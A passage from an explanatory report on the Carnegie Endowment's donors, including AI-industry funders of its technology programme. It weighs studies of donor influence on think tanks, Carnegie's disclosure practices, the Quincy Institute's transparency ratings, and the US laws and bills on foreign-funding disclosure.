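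Defence companies gave even less. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries America, part of a large Japanese arms maker, gave the Asia Program a gift in the same band as the oil companies' gifts. None of the big American weapons manufacturers gave $25,000 or more. Carnegie is not among the ten largest recipients of Pentagon contractors' money in the Quincy Institute's tracker, where the tenth-largest has received only $1 million since 2019.

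### What two studies found

Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas looked beyond individual scandals in a study of 45 think tanks that analyse nuclear weapons, which the Quincy Institute summarises at length. All 45 acknowledged money from companies that work on nuclear weapons or from governments with an interest in keeping them deployed.

The two researchers also interviewed dozens of current and former think-tank staff, along with grant managers. One grant manager said recipients knew they "might not be funded next time around if they're very disloyal". A former analyst described the work as "a kind of propaganda". Egeland and Pelopidas concluded that this funding has real effects on intellectual freedom, through self-censorship and sometimes censorship by donors.

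This is better evidence of influence than a list of gifts, because people on both sides of the transaction described how it worked. It does not show how common the problem is, since people with a grievance may have been more willing to talk. The study also had no unfunded think tanks for comparison, because all 45 took the money.

Carnegie's nuclear programme has donors of the kind they worried about, including the US Department of Energy, which maintains American warheads. It also takes money from the Ploughshares Fund, a foundation that works to reduce and eliminate nuclear weapons, so any pressure from donors would not all be in the same direction.

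The second study, *Defense Contractor Funded Think Tanks Dominate Ukraine Debate* (Freeman, 2023), examined which think tanks journalists cited in articles on American military involvement in Ukraine. Freeman could identify donors for 27 of them, and 21 of those received money from the defence industry. The articles cited think tanks with such money seven times as often as those without it.

The ratio is less dramatic than it sounds because there were three and a half times as many defence-funded think tanks as think tanks without defence money. On these figures, the average defence-funded think tank got about twice as many citations as the average one without. Large think tanks tend to have more donors of every kind, more Ukraine specialists and more press officers, which could account for much of the remaining difference. Freeman found that readers mostly heard from organisations with a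 possible conflict of interest and that the articles rarely mentioned it, but his count does not show that a contractor changed anyone's opinion of the war.

The Quincy Institute accepts this limit in principle, saying in its brief that nothing in the tracker's data implies causation and that donors may seek out people who already agree with them. Its 2026 press release was less careful, suggesting that the funding "might explain" why so many think tanks supported the American attack on Iran that February. Three of the war supporters it named, the American Enterprise Institute, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies and the Washington Institute for Near East Policy, do not disclose their donors, so the tracker cannot link their views to any funding. According to Quincy's brief, two of the three have policies against taking foreign government funds.

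### The replies

Brookings responded to the Times's 2014 investigation by complaining of "major omissions, distortions, and errors", according to KQED's *U.S. Think Tanks Influenced by Foreign Governments?* (2014). The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Debate Over Foreign Funding of U.S. Think Tanks* (2014), a longer response by someone who had studied and advised think tanks for 25 years, agreed that the Times had raised an important issue but said it had put good reputations at risk. Its subtitle parodied the question about party membership that anti-communist investigators asked witnesses in the 1950s, asking about a job at a think tank instead.

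The Carnegie Endowment's main defence is its funding policy, which denies donors control over drafts, participants and findings and prohibits any gift with an explicit or implicit quid pro quo, including "anything that could be construed as fee-for-service". A contract like Norway's, with its target for American spending, would plainly break that policy.

The rules are weaker against subtler pressure. They bar donors from approving drafts, but not from reading and commenting on them. The Atlantic Council once let the Emirati ambassador comment on a draft report on Iran, and its author accepted some of his smaller suggestions but kept her main argument. Rules about donors also cannot stop a scholar from softening a paragraph on her own. Brookings had strict policies in 2014, yet Ali said one subject was off limits at its Qatar centre. Carnegie's policy is a reason to doubt that it sells conclusions,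 but it is not much evidence about self-censorship, which would not break the policy.

The diversity of Carnegie's donors is a better answer to that worry. Apart from Japan, no foreign government body gave as much as $550,000 in fiscal 2024, and Carnegie could lose any one of these smaller donors without serious harm. A single programme is more exposed. Carnegie's centre in Beirut received money that year from Britain's foreign office and Switzerland's foreign ministry, and losing one of those grants may affect the scholars there even if it makes little difference to Carnegie's overall budget.

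Think tanks also argue that donors choose scholars whose views they already like. William Antholis, then managing director of Brookings, told Lipton and colleagues that "the scholars are their own agents". This is probably true of most scholars, which would mean they aren't selling their opinions. But if governments and companies pay for one side of an argument and nobody pays for the other, Congress will hear more from the first side even when every witness is sincere.

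Quincy also takes part in these debates. It says it wants to expose the dangers of an "overly militarized American foreign policy", and it chose to track foreign governments and Pentagon contractors partly because it believes they benefit from such a policy. The Quincy Institute's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) describes direct advocacy and efforts to "influence outcomes" in Washington. Quincy's founding donors in 2019 included George Soros's Open Society Foundations and the Charles Koch Foundation.

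Carnegie shares some of these backers. Open Society gave it at least $2 million in fiscal 2024, and Stand Together Trust, part of Koch's philanthropic network, gave at least $550,000. Open Society also helped pay for the Center for International Policy's earlier report on foreign funding of think tanks (2021).

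## What Carnegie discloses and what the law requires

The public knows that Open Society and the Koch network fund Carnegie because Carnegie publishes their names, which no American law requires it to do. Some sources give more detail about a particular gift than others.

| Source | Donors it covers | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie's annual report | Nearly all who gave $5,000 or more | Band | Programme or centre |
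| Technology programme's donor page | 34 funders, undated | None | None |
| Public copy of Form 990 | Usually none | Totals only | None |
| Funders' databases and tax returns | Mostly foundations | Exact | From a vague heading to a named researcher |
| Acknowledgements in papers | Project funders, at Carnegie's discretion | Optional | The paper itself |

The annual report is the best single source. The Carnegie Endowment has posted one on its website for every year since 2015, so a reader can follow a donor over a decade.

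The technology programme's own page names only three of the 14 donors listed under the programme in the Carnegie Endowment's 2024 annual report: the Gates Foundation, the Hewlett Foundation and Omidyar Network. Google, OpenAI, Ford and McGovern are among those missing. The page still lists Facebook and Twitter under names the companies dropped in 2021 and 2023, so it is probably several years old. Carnegie is hardly hiding the missing donors, since it names them in the annual report. But someone checking who paid for an AI paper would probably try the programme's page first, and it has no note that the list is out of date.

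Charities report their large donors to the tax authority on Schedule B, an attachment to Form 990, but most can remove the names from the public copy. Foundations have to list the grants they pay in their own returns, so researchers can reconstruct part of Carnegie's income from those. Companies, individuals and foreign governments don't file such returns. Grantable has found $75.3 million in grants to Carnegie from 74 funders between 2021 and 2024. Carnegie recorded about $121 million in contributions in fiscal 2022 to 2024 alone, so more than a third of the money is missing from the foundations' returns.

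Readers can still use the returns to correct a false impression left by Carnegie's donor list. Grantable records two grants from the Tavitian Foundation in 2023 and 2024, totaling $10.8 million, while Carnegie's fiscal 2024 list puts the foundation in a band below $1 million. Most of the money presumably reached Carnegie in a different fiscal year.

Funders' own databases vary considerably in detail. Carnegie Corporation of New York publishes exact sums, including a $1.9 million grant in 2023, but files its recent grants to the Endowment under the broad heading "International Peace and Security". Good Ventures lists the amount, length, purpose and lead researcher of Open Philanthropy's 2025 grant. OpenAI's gift appears only in the Endowment's annual report.

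An acknowledgement in a paper would be the most useful disclosure, because it ties the money to a particular piece of work. Under the Carnegie Endowment's funding policy, donors to a project "may be acknowledged" in publications and official testimony "as appropriate", which leaves the choice to Carnegie. A reader who finds no acknowledgement can't tell whether the paper had no outside funder or Carnegie decided not to mention one.

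### Anonymous donors

Carnegie lets some donors stay anonymous, citing "political sensitivities in the regions where Carnegie centers operate". It says these cases are rare and require its board's approval. The reason is plausible, since Carnegie had to close its Moscow centre after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and a businessman in the Middle East could get into trouble for funding research that embarrasses his government.

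The rule had little effect in fiscal 2024. The only anonymous donor was a family foundation that gave $5,000, about 0.01% of the cash Carnegie received from donors. The gift was for general support, not for a centre in a dangerous place, so the political risk isn't obvious. By comparison, the Brookings Institution took just under $4 million from nine anonymous sources in 2023, according to the Quincy Institute.

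Intermediaries hide the original source of more of the Carnegie Endowment's money than anonymous gifts do. Carnegie accepts some gifts through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity whose holders recommend where the money should go. It says it knows and vets these donors even when it doesn't name them. Tides, another intermediary, gave at least 200 times as much as the anonymous foundation, but its gift doesn't count as anonymous because the donor list names Tides.

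### Scoring the disclosure

Transparify, the first group to rate think tanks' financial transparency on a large scale, last updated its ratings in 2018. Its method was partly to embarrass think tanks into improving. Charts published by On Think Tanks (2016), an organisation that studies the sector, show that Transparify contacted 25 think tanks in Britain and that 14 of them put more funding data online. The average British score rose from 2.0 to 3.4 stars in a year.

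The Quincy Institute's tracker now does a similar job for American foreign-policy think tanks. It gives up to five stars based on five questions, and Carnegie's 2024 report appears to earn four.

| Quincy's question | Carnegie's 2024 report | Stars |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a public list of donors? | Yes | 1 |
| Is it free of anonymous donors who gave $10,000 or more? | Yes, the only one gave $5,000 | 1 |
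| Does the think tank update it every year? | Yes | 1 |
| Does it give exact amounts? (worth two stars) | No | 0 |
| If not, does it use at least four bands? | Yes, seven | 1 |

Quincy seems to have given Carnegie a lower score in January 2025. Its brief names nine think tanks with four or five stars, and Carnegie isn't one of them. The most likely explanation is that an earlier donor list included an anonymous gift of $10,000 or more, since the brief used data from 2019 to 2023. Carnegie's policy doesn't limit the size of anonymous gifts. There is a small chance that Carnegie did get four stars, because the brief gives the number of high scorers as nine in one place and ten in another.

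The difference between three stars and four is a poor measure of how well readers can trace AI money. Quincy criticises the Council on Foreign Relations for a top corporate band that starts at $100,000 and has no upper limit. Carnegie's top band, which starts at $2 million, has the same flaw, as Japan's gift shows. The score also doesn't account for intermediaries or for how easily readers can find the donor list.

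Carnegie still discloses far more than many of its peers. Eighteen of the 50 think tanks in Quincy's brief named no donors. After the tracker expanded to 75 think tanks, 30 named none, according to *Weapons makers, foreign states lavish $32 million on US think tanks*, an article in Quincy's online magazine, Responsible Statecraft.

Carnegie's website displays four stars from Charity Navigator and a "Platinum Transparency" seal, but the Quincy Institute points out that such ratings don't measure whether a charity reveals its funders. One item Charity Navigator scores is whether a charity includes its website address on its tax form, and Carnegie gets 100 percent on it.

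### The AI money outside the tracker

The Think Tank Funding Tracker covers only foreign governments, the US government and Pentagon contractors, so it leaves out foundations and individuals. Its *About* page defines the contractors as the 100 largest defence companies by revenue, plus nine others, including IBM, Palantir and Accenture. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI are not on its *All Donors* list, although all four have had Pentagon contracts.

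Of the 14 donors to Carnegie's technology programme in fiscal 2024, the tracker's rules cover only Canada's foreign ministry. They exclude McGovern, Tides and OpenAI, as well as Open Philanthropy's grants to Matt Sheehan's project, so readers can learn almost nothing from Carnegie's total in the tracker about who pays for its AI work. Quincy says it didn't have the resources to track every kind of donor.

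### What the law requires

American think tanks have no general duty to name their donors publicly. Two narrower rules apply when their scholars testify to Congress or work on behalf of foreigners.

The House of Representatives asks witnesses to disclose, on a "Truth in Testimony" form, federal grants and contracts, and payments from foreign governments, that relate to the subject of the hearing. The Senate has no equivalent form. A Carnegie scholar testifying to the House about AI might have to report a Canadian government grant, but not one from OpenAI or Open Philanthropy. Some witnesses volunteer more. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute disclosed his employer's funding from Northrop Grumman, Lockheed Martin and General Atomics before a hearing on drone swarms. Others ignore the form or say they are testifying in a personal capacity.

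The second rule is the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) of 1938. It requires people who do political or publicity work in the United States at the request or under the direction of a foreign government, company or other "foreign principal" to register with the Justice Department. Taking a foreign grant does not alone make a think tank an agent. The act also exempts people who engage only in genuine academic or scientific work, but under the department's regulations they lose the exemption if they engage in political activity for the foreign principal. Since think tanks try to change policy, the exemption may protect them less than it appears. Their better defence is that they reached their own conclusions. Norway's agreement with the Center for Global Development, which set a target for American spending, would have made that harder to argue.

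In February 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi told prosecutors to bring criminal charges under FARA only for conduct that resembles traditional espionage. She told the Justice Department's FARA unit to focus on civil enforcement and guidance. A think tank with a foreign grant that might fall under FARA is now unlikely to face a criminal case, though it may still have to register.

In 2020 the State Department asked think tanks that wanted to deal with it to disclose their foreign government funding prominently on their websites. The Biden administration dropped the request in 2023 without explanation, according to the Quincy Institute.

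### Bills before Congress

The bill that has advanced furthest is the *Foreign Funding Transparency Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), which would make certain tax-exempt organisations disclose information about foreign contributions. The House Ways and Means Committee approved it in July and reported it to the full House on August 27. According to *House committee passes Foreign Funding Transparency Act to expose foreign donations* (Mizell, 2026), organisations would report the donations to the tax authority, so outsiders would benefit only if those reports became public.

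A bill from Representative Lance Gooden, a Texas Republican, targets think tanks more directly. It would require charities to publicly disclose any gift above $10,000 from a foreign government or political party, according to his office's *Gooden Introduces Bill to Expose Foreign Influence in U.S. Think Tanks, Nonprofits*. Gooden had introduced it several times before June 2025. Congress Docket's page on the *Think Tank and Nonprofit Foreign Influence Disclosure Act* (2025) shows no action since the House referred it to committee that month. The bill would probably change little at Carnegie, which already names governments that give $5,000 or more.

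The Senate's *Foreign Registration Obligations for Nonprofit Transparency Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would go further by treating certain nonprofits that receive money from "countries of concern" as foreign agents under FARA. Carnegie's rule against taking money from undemocratic governments might not keep it outside such a law, because a foreign principal can also be a company. In fiscal 2024, the Chinese subsidiaries of Intel and Mitsubishi each gave at least $25,000 to Carnegie China. Whether those gifts would count depends on the bill's final wording and which countries it covers.

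A Senate committee also advanced a bipartisan bill on foreign lobbying in June, according to IANS's *US Senate advances bill to counter foreign influence, hidden lobbying* (2026). These bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends in early January. They target foreign money, so none would make Carnegie reveal more about its American AI donors.

### Whether disclosure should be compulsory

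The Quincy Institute wants a broader law that would require any nonprofit that tries to influence public policy to name every company, foreign government and US government body that gave it more than $10,000. The Justice Department could fine nonprofits that refused.

The best argument for requiring disclosure is that a voluntary system puts open think tanks at a disadvantage. Carnegie appears sixth in the tracker's ranking for foreign government money because it publishes its donors. The American Enterprise Institute doesn't, so it can't appear in any such ranking, even though one of its moderators publicly thanked Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman for their support at an event. Think tanks that keep their donors secret supplied 34 percent of the think-tank witnesses before the House Foreign Affairs Committee between 2021 and 2024. Their scholars may be independent of those donors, but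 lawmakers have no way to check.

Opponents worry first about safety. On Think Tanks' *Do US think tanks have a financial disclosure problem?* (2025), by a co-author of Quincy's brief, accepts that think tanks in authoritarian countries may have good reason to fear legal attacks over their funding, but argues that most North American ones have no such excuse. Carnegie doesn't fit neatly into either group, because it is American but has centres in places such as Beirut. Quincy's proposal would largely avoid the problem because it leaves out individual donors, who are the most likely to need protection. A company operating under a hostile government could still be at risk.

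A longer list of donors would also give critics more material for political attacks. Quincy itself warns that FARA is so vague that it has been used to attack nonprofits. Some members of Congress accused the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, of acting as China's agent because of its friendly contacts with Chinese officials, but Quincy found no evidence for the charge.

The most serious legal obstacle is the Supreme Court's 2021 ruling in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta*. California had required charities to give the state their Schedule B forms, which name major donors. The state was supposed to keep the forms confidential but had accidentally put almost 2,000 of them online. The court struck down the requirement 6–3 for violating the First Amendment right to freedom of association. It held that a disclosure rule must be narrowly tailored to an important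 government interest. California had demanded names from tens of thousands of charities but rarely used them to investigate fraud.

Opponents of compulsory disclosure can argue that publishing funders' names intrudes more than giving them to a state official in confidence. Supporters can answer that courts have long upheld disclosure rules for lobbying and election spending, where the public has a clear interest in knowing who is paying. Gooden's bill would probably be easier to defend than Quincy's proposal, because it covers only foreign governments and parties, and the government has a strong interest in exposing their influence. Quincy's proposal would also cover Google and OpenAI, but not McGovern, Tides or Open Philanthropy. Covering those funders would require extending the law to private foundations and charities, which would be harder to reconcile with the court's ruling.
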